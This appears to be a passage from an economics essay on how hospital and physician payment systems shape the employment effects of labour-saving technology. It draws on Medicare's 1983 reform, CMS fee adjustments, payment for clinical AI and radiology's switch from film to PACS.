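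Suppose new software saves a hospital one hour of a technician's time, which costs $60 in wages and benefits. In that hour the technician could run two more tests, each using $20 of supplies. Alternatively, the hour could go towards an extra admission, which takes 100 hours of staff time and $3,000 of drugs and supplies. Under fee-for-service, each test brings in $70 and the itemised bill for the stay comes to $12,000. Under prospective payment, the stay also brings in $12,000, but that sum covers any tests. Under a global budget, neither the tests nor the admission brings in extra revenue. The table compares each use of the hour with leaving the technician idle.

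| Use of the saved hour | Fee-for-service | Fixed payment per stay | Global budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more tests | +$100 | −$40 | −$40 |
| One hour towards an extra admission | +$90 | +$90 | −$30 |
| Employ the technician for one hour less | +$60 | +$60 | +$60 |

When technology saves an hour of staff time, a fee-for-service hospital gains most by using that hour for more tests if patients are waiting, and by cutting the hour if they aren't. A hospital paid per stay can gain by admitting more patients or employing fewer staff, but a hospital on a global budget gains only by employing fewer staff.

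Under fee-for-service, the result depends on the fee. If the payer cuts the fee to $45 because the test now takes less labour, the two tests earn $50, and the hospital gains more by cutting the hour. The two choices are equally profitable at a fee of $50. A payer that keeps the whole saving can therefore lead the hospital to cut staff instead of expanding care, unless the lower price attracts many more patients, which the RAND results make unlikely.

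Hospitals also rarely save a whole hour of one person's time. If software saves ten nurses six minutes each, the hospital can't send any of them home, so under all three systems the first effect is often a slightly easier shift.

### The 1983 reform

Until 1983 Medicare reimbursed each hospital for a share of its costs equal to Medicare's share of its patient days. If Medicare patients accounted for half of a hospital's patient days, Medicare paid back fifty cents of every extra dollar the hospital spent on nurses or machines. In October 1983 Medicare began paying a fixed sum for each stay based on the patient's diagnosis, so that hospital then paid the full cost of an extra nurse. But Congress found it hard to design a fixed payment for buildings and equipment, so Medicare kept reimbursing those at cost for another eight years and did not fully switch to fixed payments until 2001. During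 those eight years a machine still cost the hospital fifty cents on the dollar, so the price of labour relative to capital had doubled.

Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, used this accident to test whether hospitals replace staff with technology when staff become relatively expensive. They took annual survey data on about 6,200 hospitals from 1980 to 1986, leaving out four states, including Maryland, that had their own payment rules. The reform mattered more to hospitals with more Medicare patients. On average Medicare accounted for 38% of inpatient days, but the share varied widely, and about 15% of hospitals, such as children's and psychiatric hospitals, were exempt. Their basic equation was:

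outcome = hospital effect + year effect + β × (after 1983) × (Medicare share in 1983) + error

The hospital effect removes permanent differences between hospitals, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them at once, such as inflation. The coefficient β therefore measures how much more the outcome changed after 1983 in hospitals that relied more on Medicare. This difference reflects the reform's effect only if the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the reform. Acemoglu and Finkelstein found little sign that the two groups were diverging before it.

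They measured the capital-labour ratio as depreciation divided by operating expenses, which averaged 4.5%. Their estimate of β was 1.13, which means the ratio rose by about 0.43 percentage points, or roughly 10%, over the first three years at a hospital with the average Medicare share. It rose because hospitals spent less on labour, while capital stayed about the same. They estimated that labour inputs at the average hospital were about 7.5% lower by the third year than they would have been without the reform. That fall alone would raise the ratio by 8%, but their separate estimate for the ratio implies a 13% rise by then, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. They counted all operating expenses as labour, although a little under two-thirds was payroll, but the results were similar when they used payroll or employment instead. These figures again leave out most doctors.

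Hospitals that relied more on Medicare adopted more technology. The average hospital added about one extra type of facility to the 25 it already had. Acemoglu and Finkelstein also examined ten advanced technologies separately and found the strongest evidence for CT scanners, open-heart surgery and neonatal intensive care. Among hospitals without a CT scanner in 1980, they estimate that the reform raised the share that had bought one by 1986 by about nine percentage points. The neonatal result is odd because newborns are not Medicare patients. They suggest that managers may have turned their attention to patients who had become relatively more profitable.

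The data do not show whether machines replaced particular workers. Shorter stays are one likely reason hospitals used less labour, since more intensive treatment at the start can spare several days of routine nursing, and stays did shorten more in hospitals that relied on Medicare. Those hospitals also came to employ more registered nurses relative to less-trained practical nurses, though that shift had begun before the reform. Some of the fall in labour may reflect work that hospitals handed to outside organisations, but it cannot reflect patients moving to a hospital's own outpatient department, because the survey counted staff there too.

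In the example above, a hospital paid per stay gains from extra admissions, but Medicare admissions fell after 1983. Reviewers checked whether admissions were necessary, and Medicare still reimbursed outpatient care at cost, which gave hospitals good reason to move minor surgery to outpatient departments. The reform is the clearest evidence that American hospitals employ fewer people when payment makes labour expensive. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it raised the cost of labour without making anyone more productive. Medicare also no longer subsidises capital, so a hospital that buys software today usually pays the full price.

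### How doctors respond to fees

Medicare still pays doctors by the service, and the size of the fee affects how much they do. In 1997, Medicare merged the 210 areas it used to adjust fees for local costs into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) compares areas where fees rose with areas where they fell. A 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care, a supply elasticity of about 1.5. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly than care that leaves doctors less choice, and doctors who were not radiologists provided more MRI scans when fees were higher. Clemens and Gottlieb found only small effects on patients' health, though these estimates were not very precise.

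An earlier analysis by Jack Hadley and James Reschovsky (2006) also found that doctors provide more care when Medicare pays higher fees. Healthcare Economist's *Medicare Fees and Physicians’ Medicare Service Volume* (2010) reports their estimates of the fee elasticity, which are 0.12 to 0.61 for the number of Medicare patients a doctor treats and 1.04 to 1.71 for the amount of care each patient receives. Federal budget forecasters had long assumed the opposite, that doctors respond to a fee cut by providing more care and so recover 30% to 50% of the lost income.

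These figures are the best support so far for the claim that AI will expand care. If software lets a surgeon do an operation in less time and the fee stays the same, the surgeon earns more per hour, much as if the fee had risen. The supply response of 1.5 is several times larger than patients' response to price, and it does not depend on savings reaching patients.

The argument has limits, partly because Medicare changed only its own fees. Some of the extra care probably came from time that doctors would otherwise have spent on private patients. Software speeds up work for all patients, so it gives doctors no such reason to switch. The fee changes were also only a few per cent, far smaller than a 50% productivity gain. Most importantly, faster clinicians can create work only if they decide how much care to provide. Cataract surgeons and cardiologists who own a scanner do, but radiologists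 mostly read scans ordered by other doctors, who earn nothing extra when the radiologist works faster.

### How Medicare takes back savings

Medicare's fee for each service is based on relative value units (RVUs) for the doctor's work, the costs of the practice (such as staff, equipment and supplies) and malpractice insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, adjusts these units for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. If a service starts to need less time or cheaper equipment, its fee should fall, but only after CMS changes its RVUs. To make these changes, CMS has usually relied on a committee, convened by the American Medical Association (AMA), that surveys doctors about how long each service takes.

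Medicare can take years to adjust its fees when technology lowers costs. Most American radiology departments replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, but Medicare's fees continued to cover film, chemicals and film processors until 2015. That year CMS removed these items from about 600 imaging codes and added a computer workstation instead. It priced the workstation at about $2,500, the cost of a desktop computer, because it had received no invoices for the systems hospitals actually used. For roughly a decade, owners of imaging equipment kept what they saved on film, although Congress cut many imaging fees for other reasons in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. Since 2017 Medicare has also paid 20% less for X-rays taken on film, a cut Congress made to push the remaining users to switch.

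In 2026 CMS cut the work RVUs of most services by 2.5%, along with the time it assumes a doctor spends on the service itself, without waiting for the committee. CMS calls this the efficiency adjustment and will calculate a new one every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). CMS argued that doctors get faster at procedures, scans and tests as they gain experience and technology improves, but that fees rarely reflect this because the surveys have low response rates, the doctors who answer have an interest in the result, and the committee seldom reviews most codes. In its statement in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS also criticized the "long-standing overvaluation of certain procedures" at the expense of primary care.

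The adjustment does not apply to services that Medicare pays for by time, because a 30-minute therapy session cannot be done in less time. HAP USA's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule for 2026* lists the main exemptions as time-based codes (including ordinary office visits), services on Medicare's telehealth list, and new codes. CMS also exempted maternity care. The AMA counted only 393 exempt services in the proposed version of the rule.

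*A Halloween “treat”*, from the Washington consultancy McDermott+, explains that CMS arrived at its 2.5% cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, its measure of doctors' costs. That adjustment tracks productivity across the private economy outside farming. CMS therefore assumes that a radiologist's productivity grows as fast as everyone else's, and it makes the same cut whether a procedure now takes half as long or the same time as before.

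The 2.5% cut is much smaller than the productivity gains people expect from AI. Reading a CT scan of the head without contrast carried 0.85 work RVUs, so the adjustment took about 70 cents off the fee. If software made radiologists 50% faster, each scan would take a third less time. At 2.5% every three years, CMS would need sixteen adjustments over 45 years to cut the scan's work RVUs by a third. CMS could cut payment faster by revaluing a particular code, but its record with film suggests that it may not.

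Medicare also does not keep the savings. By law, changes in RVUs may not raise or lower total spending by more than $20 million, so when CMS cut the RVUs of thousands of procedures, it had to raise the 2026 conversion factor by 0.49%. The savings on scans and surgery went mostly to doctors who bill for office visits and therapy. In the hours formula, pass-through to Medicare as a whole is close to zero, and patients see only a small change in relative prices.

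The adjustment affects doctors' workloads more directly. Many hospitals pay doctors by work RVUs or set annual work RVU targets. A radiologist whose contract uses the new values has to read 2.6% more scans to reach the same total. This encourages each doctor to do more work but gives hospitals no reason to hire more doctors.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment* reports that 34 medical organisations wrote to congressional leaders that the adjustment was "flawed" and that repeated cuts would severely affect doctors' pay. Susan Huang, chief physician executive of the 51-hospital Providence system, warned that affected doctors would in effect get no increase from Medicare in 2026, which might make it harder for patients to find a doctor. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also objected. AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule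 for 2026* reports a CMS estimate that all the changes in the 2026 rule would together reduce radiology's payments by 2%.

The best-supported objection is that many procedures have not become faster. In *Longitudinal Trends in Efficiency and Complexity of Surgical Procedures*, Christopher Childers and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million operations and found that operating times rose by 3.1% between 2019 and 2023. Times rose or stayed about the same for about nine in ten types of operation. The American College of Surgeons, which supplied the data, opposes the adjustment, but operating times are easy to record and hard to distort. The finding is a good argument against cutting every surgical fee by the same amount. It does not show that the fees were right originally, because a fee can be based on an inflated time estimate that nobody has corrected.

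CMS made no second efficiency cut in its 2027 rule, and on the three-year cycle the next is due in 2029. Doctors' fees will still fall, because the conversion factor drops by 2.31%, from $33.40 to $32.63. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of this drop to the end of a 2.5% increase that Congress had granted for 2026 alone. The other changes, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, are a 0.25% increase set by law and a 0.12% cut to keep spending level. Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate implies that a 2.31% fee cut would reduce care for Medicare patients by about 3.5%. The actual reduction will probably be smaller, since few doctors will have expanded their practices for a one-year increase.

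The 2027 rule targets a different kind of savings. When a doctor bills for an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, some of the work overlaps, so CMS will now pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two, rather than the 50% less it had proposed. CMS's July proposal, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), also included lower values for remote monitoring, because the devices might now cost less than CMS had first estimated. It also included a plan to phase out a step that ties practice costs to survey data from 2007 or earlier. CMS wants to replace surveys with cost data that it can audit and update routinely. If it succeeds, fees will follow costs more quickly, and practices will keep the savings from new technology for a shorter time.

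### Working to a fixed budget

Hospitals and health plans that work to a fixed budget have the strongest reason to provide less care. The best-controlled evidence comes from the HMO in RAND's experiment, the Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound in Seattle, which received a fixed sum per member. *A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice on Use of Services* (Manning, Leibowitz and colleagues, 1984) compared 1,149 people RAND had assigned to the cooperative with 431 it had assigned to free care from any fee-for-service doctor. The cooperative's members had about 40% fewer hospital admissions and used care worth about 25% less, but they visited doctors about as often. Neither group paid for care, so patients' own costs cannot explain the difference.

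Plans of this type also employ fewer doctors. Jonathan Weiner (2004), in *Prepaid Group Practice Staffing and U.S. Physician Supply*, studied Kaiser Permanente and similar organisations, which together had more than eight million members, and calculated that they had 22% to 37% fewer doctors per member than the country as a whole. He adjusted for members' ages and for care they received elsewhere, but people choose these plans, so his adjustments can't remove every difference between members and non-members. Fixed payment may also attract managers who would run a lean organisation anyway.

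Maryland has tried something similar statewide. The state sets hospital charges for all insurers, and in 2014 it gave nearly every general hospital an annual revenue budget. Hospitals still bill for each service, but they may raise their charges within limits to reach the budget if they treat fewer patients than expected, and they must lower them if they treat more. Hospitals therefore gain almost no revenue from providing more care.

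The results were modest. RTI International, which evaluated the programme for CMS, estimated that over the first four and a half years Medicare's total spending per patient grew 2.8% less than in comparable areas, with hospital spending 4.1% lower. *Changes in Health Care Use Associated With the Introduction of Hospital Global Budgets in Maryland* (Eric Roberts and colleagues, 2018) found no consistent change in hospital use after two years that could be attributed to the budgets. One reason may be that the budgets covered hospitals but not doctors, who decide on most admissions and still earned a fee for each service. Neither study was designed to measure staffing, so the Maryland results provide little evidence on whether hospitals with fixed budgets use saved time to cut posts.

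From 2003, England's National Health Service replaced fixed contracts for many hospitals with a set price per patient treated, while Scotland kept its fixed budgets. *Has Payment by Results Affected the Way That English Hospitals Provide Care?* (Farrar et al., 2009) compared the two countries. Hospital stays shortened faster in England, and the share of patients treated without an overnight stay rose faster. There was also some evidence that English hospitals treated more people. Paying per patient encouraged hospitals to send each patient home sooner, as it had in America after 1983, but because England had long waiting lists, at least some of the saved bed-days went to new patients.

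Fixed budgets do not always mean fewer staff. During the pandemic the NHS went back to largely fixed payments, and by 2023 its hospitals employed over 10% more doctors and nurses than in 2019. They treated few, if any, more patients, partly because of sicker patients, full beds and staff absence. The government had decided to hire, and under a fixed budget such decisions affect headcount more than productivity does.

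### Paying for AI

Medicare pays nothing extra for most of the AI that clinicians use. CMS generally treats software licences as part of a practice's overheads, like rent. A radiology group that buys software to speed up reading pays for it, receives the same fee as before and keeps whatever time it saves. Like the fee-for-service hospital in the example, it can use that time to read more scans or cut hours. The same is true of scribes, except that they may also change the level at which doctors bill visits.

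Medicare does pay hospitals a temporary supplement for some new technology, on top of its fixed payments. The supplement is usually up to 65% of the technology's cost, for no more than three years. In October 2020, Viz.ai's software became the first AI product to receive one, at up to $1,040 a patient. The software looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. More recent supplements can be much smaller. The ACR reports one for the 2027 fiscal year with a maximum of $137.53 a case. It also reports that, from the 2028 applications onwards, CMS will close a route that let some devices qualify more easily. Every product will then have to substantially improve patients' care, so software that only saves staff time will not qualify.

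These supplements come on top of everything else Medicare pays for the stay, and the radiologist still receives a fee for reading the scan. The mammography software add-on likewise paid for a computer's reading in addition to a doctor's. Such payments raise spending and encourage hospitals to use AI alongside clinicians, but they don't reward hospitals for using fewer clinicians.

One exception is a test for diabetic eye disease. A clinic photographs the patient's retina, and software decides, without an eye doctor, whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Since 2022 Medicare has paid a national fee of about $40 to $45 for this test. The fee contains no work RVUs because no doctor reads the images, so Medicare directly rewards clinics for using software in place of a doctor. Eye doctors may still gain patients, since many people with diabetes had skipped the eye exam and the software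 refers some of them for treatment.

In December 2025 CMS announced ACCESS, a ten-year trial due to start in July 2026. Organisations that use technology to manage conditions such as high blood pressure and depression will receive a recurring payment for each patient, with the full amount depending on results. An organisation that gets the same results with fewer nurses keeps the savings. But CMS has also moved to protect staff in other programmes. Its proposal for 2027 would have paid for remote monitoring only when the practice's own employees, rather than contractors, did the work.

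Katz proposes letting software read normal mammograms without a radiologist. For most scans, doctors' fees still discourage this, because Medicare pays the professional part of an imaging fee only when a doctor interprets the images. For the head CT, the work component of that part will be worth about $27 in 2027. A group that let software sign the report would save a few minutes of a radiologist's time but lose the whole professional fee, so it does better to have the radiologist read faster and sign. A hospital with a global budget would lose no revenue by leaving the radiologist out.

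## Radiology's move from film to digital images

People who expect AI to expand healthcare jobs often cite radiology's switch from film to screens, as Mousa does. American hospitals mostly made the switch between the late 1990s and the late 2000s by buying picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store X-rays and scans on a server and display them on any connected computer. Imaging volume grew very quickly for the first few years, enough to keep up with the faster work, but then it almost stopped growing and no longer kept up.

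### The work that film required

CT and MRI scanners produced digital data long before PACS, but technologists printed the results on film for radiologists to read. Film needed a lot of handling, mostly by people who were not doctors.

| Step | With film | With PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier images | A clerk searches the film library or an outside warehouse | The radiologist opens them on screen |
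| Taking the image | A technologist exposes the film, develops it and waits to see if it is usable | The technologist checks it on a screen almost at once |
| Preparing it for reading | A clerk hangs old and new films on a light box | Software lists the next case |
| Reading | The radiologist looks across sheets of film and dictates a report | The radiologist scrolls through the images and dictates a report |
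| Showing it to the patient's doctor | The doctor walks to the radiology department, or a clerk lends out the film | The doctor opens it on a computer |
| Storage | A clerk files the film | The server keeps it |

Developing each image took three to five minutes, and most patients needed several, according to VUMC News, published by Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The radiology director at Nassau Health Care in New York said it lost a quarter of its films before it installed PACS.

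Siegel, Casey and Kessler report in *Evolving Technology* that before the Baltimore Veterans Affairs (VA) Medical Center opened without film in 1993, engineers counted 59 steps in ordering, taking, reading and reviewing one inpatient chest X-ray. Replacing film with PACS removed only 11. The hospital cut the process to eight steps by connecting PACS to its other computer systems, abandoning paper and later adopting speech recognition. Eliot Siegel, who ran the department, concluded that PACS was mainly useful as a tool for redesigning the work.

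### How much more each person did

Radiologists read only somewhat faster on a screen than on film. Reiner, Siegel and Hooper timed four radiologists and found that reading CT scans took 16.2% less time on a workstation, which allows about 19% more scans an hour. At Baltimore, reading portable X-rays and images of bones and joints took about 8% less time. Yet in a 2005 talk, reported by Erik Ridley in *Getting the most out of your PACS*, Siegel said his radiologists' overall productivity had risen by more than 50%.

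Most of that gain must have come from something other than faster reading, and fewer interruptions are one likely source. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999) found that once doctors at Baltimore could see images on their own computers, they consulted radiologists in person 82% less often about plain X-rays and 44% less often about cross-sectional scans such as CT. Some of the conversations that no longer took place had probably helped patients, so not all of the time saved had been wasted before.

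Most other studies compare a department before and after it installed PACS. Mousa cites one from Vancouver General Hospital, where productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. These comparisons can mislead because output per radiologist rises when doctors order more scans and the department hires nobody, whether or not the software helped, and because hospitals also bought other equipment in the same years. *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (Lepanto, Paré and colleagues, 2005) found that CT productivity at a Montreal hospital was up 46% after a year, but the hospital had introduced multi-slice scanners, which take many images in one rotation, at the same time. MRI productivity, which did not benefit from the new scanners, fell 5% at first and was up 16% after a year. New scanners may well explain the 98% rise at Vancouver too.

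A better design uses one hospital as a control for another. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* reports that Elkan Halpern and colleagues compared Massachusetts General Hospital with New York University's medical centre from 1994 to 2005. Massachusetts General introduced PACS one division at a time from 1995, and New York University introduced it across the department from 2003. The researchers divided one hospital's monthly output by the other's to remove any trend the two shared, then tested whether the ratio changed as PACS spread. At Massachusetts General, PACS was associated with 29% more work RVUs and 63% more technical RVUs, which cover equipment and technologists' time. The researchers found no effect at New York University, and speech recognition made no measurable difference at Massachusetts General.

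The effects on output per full-time post at Massachusetts General were similar to those on total output. If both rose by about 29%, PACS left the number of posts roughly unchanged and the department used the extra capacity to do more imaging, as Mousa describes. But the study can't separate the effect of PACS from that of anything else the hospital did differently over ten years, such as buying scanners sooner.

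There are two plausible explanations for the lack of a gain at New York University. One is that the department was still adjusting to PACS, which arrived only about two years before the data ended. The Montreal results suggest that departments can slow down while they learn a new system. The other, from Siegel, is that many hospitals installed PACS without redesigning the work around it. Sean Casey, writing with Siegel, thought many radiologists had become less efficient after the switch because they now had to manage several computers and worklists. Casey had a commercial interest in this claim, since he ran a company that read scans remotely for hospitals and had built its own worklist software, but the New York University study's null result is consistent with it.

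The most quoted national figure is a 70% rise in work relative value units (RVUs) per full-time radiologist between 1991–92 and 2006–07. Kate Madden Yee reports in *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds* that Mythreyi Bhargavan and colleagues based it on American College of Radiology surveys of radiologists. The last survey had 487 responses and a response rate of 20%. The rise was 49% on a time-adjusted measure. Procedures per radiologist grew by only 34%, so much of the 70% reflects a shift from X-rays to CT and MRI, which carry more RVUs.

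The study did not test whether PACS caused the increase. Bhargavan made that link in remarks to Yee, but the timing does not support it well. Workload per radiologist had already risen 25.1% by 2002–03, when many hospitals still used film, according to an earlier survey by the same team described in AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase* (2005). Procedures per radiologist then rose from 13,900 to 14,900 by 2006–07, or about 1.7% a year, slightly slower than the 2% a year before 2003. If PACS had greatly raised radiologists' output nationally, growth should have sped up as more hospitals adopted it.

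Technologists had more to gain because they had done much of the film handling. At Baltimore, a CT technologist's task went from 11 steps to five, and exam time fell by 45%. *Changes in technologist productivity with implementation of an enterprisewide PACS* (Reiner, Siegel and Scanlon, 2002) found that exams per full-time technologist there, which had matched the national standard under film, were 34% above it after the switch and 48% above a nearby hospital that still used film. Average gains elsewhere were smaller. In surveys reported by the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the average rose 15% with PACS, from 3,572 exams per full-time technologist to 4,098, and a further 11% in departments that added a radiology information system, which handles scheduling and reports. A study in the University of Pennsylvania's emergency department, which allowed for the difficulty of each exam, found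 that any gain for plain X-rays was probably very small. The number of patients and the arrival of trauma cases mattered far more.

### Which staff hospitals cut

Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch. Reports from individual hospitals are less reassuring. Health Imaging's *PACS & Profits* collects accounts by managers who had recently installed PACS, mostly in 2003 and 2004. Erik Ridley's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* summarises a more systematic study, which compared the same three months of each year from 2002 to 2006 at St George's Hospital in London.

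| Hospital | Scans | Radiologists | Technologists | Clerical and film-room posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St George's, London | +30% | 32 to 37 | 74.5 to 71.9 | 35 to 27.1 |
| Sacred Heart, Pennsylvania | Up, amount not given | 6 to 4, plus one part-time | 12 to 8 | Not given |
| Wyoming Valley, Pennsylvania | Not given | 14 to 9 | Not given | 6 moved to other work |
| Saints Memorial, Massachusetts | 90,000 to just over 100,000 a year | 2 recruited | Not given | Not given |
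| Nassau, New York | Not given | Not given | Not given | 27.1 to 19.3 |
| Boca Raton, Florida | Not given | Not given | Not given | 6.8 fewer |

Sacred Heart did more scans with fewer radiologists. If the part-time radiologist worked half a week, the hospital cut radiologists' time by a quarter, and each radiologist must have read at least a third more scans than before. Managers valued the saving at $498,000. They also cut a third of the technologists.

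Managers wrote these success stories for a trade magazine, naming the vendor in each and attributing every change to PACS. They don't say how the radiologists left, and some may have retired or moved to another hospital during the national shortage at the time rather than been laid off. Wyoming Valley's figures are even harder to interpret because the same account gives the hospital 11 contracted radiologists in one place and nine staff radiologists in another. Mousa's statement may therefore be true of dismissals, at least for most of the country, but not every hospital kept its radiologists. Sacred Heart used a productivity gain to employ fewer of them even though volume was rising.

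At St George's, the number of radiologists grew half as fast as the number of scans. The published gain in reports per radiologist is 18%, although the monthly averages of 336.6 and 406.9 imply 21%. If staffing had kept pace with scans, by 2006 the hospital would have had about 42 radiologists instead of 37, 97 technologists instead of 72, and 46 clerical posts instead of 27. Clerks and technologists account for most of this gap. Part of the gap may be due to digital dictation, which the hospital introduced a year after PACS, and part of it would have happened anyway.

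Film-room clerks had the least protection because PACS removed the film they filed. Ordering more scans created no filing work, so their job did not meet Bessen's condition that a machine must leave part of the task to people. Siegel says that Baltimore eliminated or redeployed most of its clerical and film-room staff. Nassau cut 29% of its radiology clerical posts, and St George's cut 23%.

Many hospitals found other work for these clerks. Wyoming Valley moved six full-time employees from the film library into vacancies in scheduling and reception. *Strategic plan allows smooth transition from film library to image service center* describes how film librarians at Massachusetts General became "image service representatives", who learned enough about computers to help radiologists with on-screen images. Barbara Hubley, who wrote the paper and managed the centre, warned other hospitals not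 to cut posts too early, because staff have to run film and digital archives side by side for some time. She expected fewer posts in the end. None of these hospitals published what became of individual clerks, so it is not known how many took a new job in the hospital and how many left.

### Did PACS cause the imaging boom?

Mousa argues that faster work led to more scans, citing a 60% rise in imaging per insured American between 2000 and 2008 and much shorter waits for results. Median reporting times for X-rays fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for admitted patients. If the elasticity were 0.2, as it is for hospital waits, halving the wait would raise volume by only 15%, a quarter of the actual rise. The elasticity would have to be about 0.7 for shorter waits to explain the whole rise.

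The best evidence for Mousa's account comes from Baltimore. Between 1993 and 1996, imaging exams per inpatient day rose 82% there, compared with 38% at the Philadelphia VA hospital, which still used film, and 11% at VA hospitals nationally. Exams per outpatient visit rose 21% at Baltimore and 1% at Philadelphia, and fell 19% nationally. Relative to Philadelphia, Baltimore's rate rose about 32% for inpatients and 20% for outpatients. Baltimore had also just moved into a new building with a new radiology department, which may have encouraged doctors to order more scans whether or not the images were on film.

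Even if PACS caused the whole difference, it was smaller than the productivity gain. If radiologists did 50% more exams an hour and inpatient exams rose 32%, their hours on inpatients would fall by 12%. Their hours on outpatients would fall by 20%. The evidence that PACS increased imaging is strongest for the Baltimore hospital, but even there volume probably didn't keep up with productivity.

*Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* (Collin, Reeves and colleagues, 2008) compared an English hospital trust that installed PACS in 2001–02 with three that had little or none. In the PACS trust, the share of outpatient appointments that led to a CT scan rose from 0.02% to 0.21%, and the odds rose 89% more than in the other trusts. But the share in one comparison trust rose from 0.03% to 0.25% without PACS, and Collin and colleagues considered it questionable to attribute the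 outpatient increase to PACS. The odds of an inpatient having a CT scan rose less in the PACS trust than elsewhere, while the share of inpatient CT scans repeated within 48 hours doubled there. Plain X-rays per patient did not clearly change.

In the United States, growth was concentrated in CT and MRI. Among Medicare patients, CT use grew by 14.3% a year from 2000 to 2005 and MRI use grew at a similar rate, while X-ray use grew slowly. PACS cut the wait for all three, and the waiting times Mousa cites are for X-rays, so if waiting were the main constraint, X-ray use should have grown quickly too. Multi-slice scanners explain the difference better. They could image an accident victim's whole body quickly enough to be useful, which made CT a routine choice in emergencies. PACS probably helped, since a scan of several hundred images is hard to read on film, but no study separates the two technologies'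 effects well.

Some of the growth came from doctors other than radiologists. Bhargavan estimated that imaging was growing by about 4% a year, but the imaging done by radiologists by only about 2%. Cardiologists and orthopaedic surgeons who bought a scanner for their own office earned a fee each time they used it, a practice known as self-referral. They didn't have to wait for a film library or a radiology queue, so PACS cannot have had much to do with their decision.

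Fear of lawsuits is another common explanation, and doctors say in surveys that it influences them, since ordering a scan is easier to defend in court than not ordering one. But doctors feared lawsuits long before 2000, and that fear would have had to grow sharply to account for a boom. *Utilization of CT and MRI scanning in Taiwan* notes that CT growth among Americans over 65 reached 9.5% between 2000 and 2006, similar to the rate in Ontario. Ontario has fewer malpractice suits and much less scope for doctors to profit from their own scanners, so these two factors probably account for less of the growth in CT than critics of American medicine assume. Both places had better scanners, digital images and an ageing population.

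### Growth stops

Economists David Lee of the scanner manufacturer GE Healthcare and Frank Levy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented the slowdown in 2012. According to MIT News, annual growth in CT use among Medicare patients fell from 14.3% in 2000–05 to 7.1% in 2006 and 1.4% in 2009. MRI growth fell from 14% to 2.6%. CT use also slowed among 1.1 million people with commercial insurance.

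A national household survey suggests the change was even more abrupt. Lang, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *National trends in advanced outpatient diagnostic imaging utilization*, counted visits that included an MRI or CT scan. Such visits rose from 64.3 per 1,000 people in 2000 to 112.6 in 2005, and were 109.1 in 2009. The survey relies on what people remember and counts visits instead of scans, so the figure for any one year is rough. But the flattening appeared in almost every age group, region and type of insurance.

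PACS was still spreading during these years, so if shorter waits had set off lasting growth, that growth should have continued. The data better fit a one-time increase, like the one after keyhole gallbladder surgery. The boom did not return later either. *Decomposition of medical imaging spending growth between 2010 and 2021* reports that imaging spending among people with employer insurance rose 35.9%, with greater use accounting for only 7.4 percentage points of the rise. Imaging's share of their health spending fell from 10.5% to 8.9%.

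Economists and radiologists disagree about what stopped the growth. The candidates include:

- **Fee cuts.** Medicare had paid more for some scans in doctors' offices than in hospital outpatient departments. From 2007 the Deficit Reduction Act capped the office payment at the hospital rate, which made it less profitable for doctors to own a scanner.
- **Prior authorisation.** Insurers began to require doctors to get approval before ordering an expensive scan, often from a specialist company called a radiology benefits manager. Lee and Levy cite an estimate that such programmes covered at least half of commercially insured people.
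- **Cost sharing.** The share of employees with a deductible of at least $1,000 rose from 10% in 2006 to 27% in 2010.
- **Fear of radiation.** Doctors and patients heard more warnings about CT, which exposes patients to far more radiation than an ordinary X-ray.

Lee and Levy thought new insurance arrangements mattered most, but Lee told Yee that no single factor was responsible. The ACR called their list incomplete. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Medical Imaging Rates Slowed Sharply Since 2006* (2012), it credited its own guidelines on when a scan is appropriate and ordering software based on them. Both sides had something at stake, since Lee's employer sold scanners and the ACR wanted Congress to believe that radiologists were already restraining imaging without further cuts.

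Scott Kennedy and Howard Forman tested the effect of the fee cuts most directly, by comparing the growth of 111 Medicare imaging codes in 2004–06 with their growth in 2006–08, as reported in Health Imaging's *Radiology: Self-referral fueled continued imaging growth after DRA*. Growth slowed by 2% in offices and by 0.7% in hospital outpatient departments. For office scans of bones, joints and muscles, each additional 1% cut in the fee was associated with about 0.2% more slowing. They found no such pattern in hospital outpatient departments, and use still grew despite the cuts. Growth had also begun to slow before the Act took effect, so Kennedy and Forman would not attribute the overall slowdown to it. Their estimate is much smaller than Clemens and Gottlieb's for Medicare fees in general, which was a 1.5% change in care for each 1% change in fees.

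None of the other policies covers everyone whose use of scans slowed. Traditional Medicare did not require prior authorisation for scans, and employers' deductibles do not apply to retired people on Medicare. High deductibles also spread too little to explain the slowdown. Even if one cut a person's scans by a fifth, extending it to another 17% of employees would lower the total by about 3% over four years. Fear of radiation cannot explain the slowdown in MRI, which uses no ionising radiation. Among people with commercial insurance, about half of that slowdown was in scans of backs, elbows and knees, which doctors had often ordered for problems that would get better without treatment.

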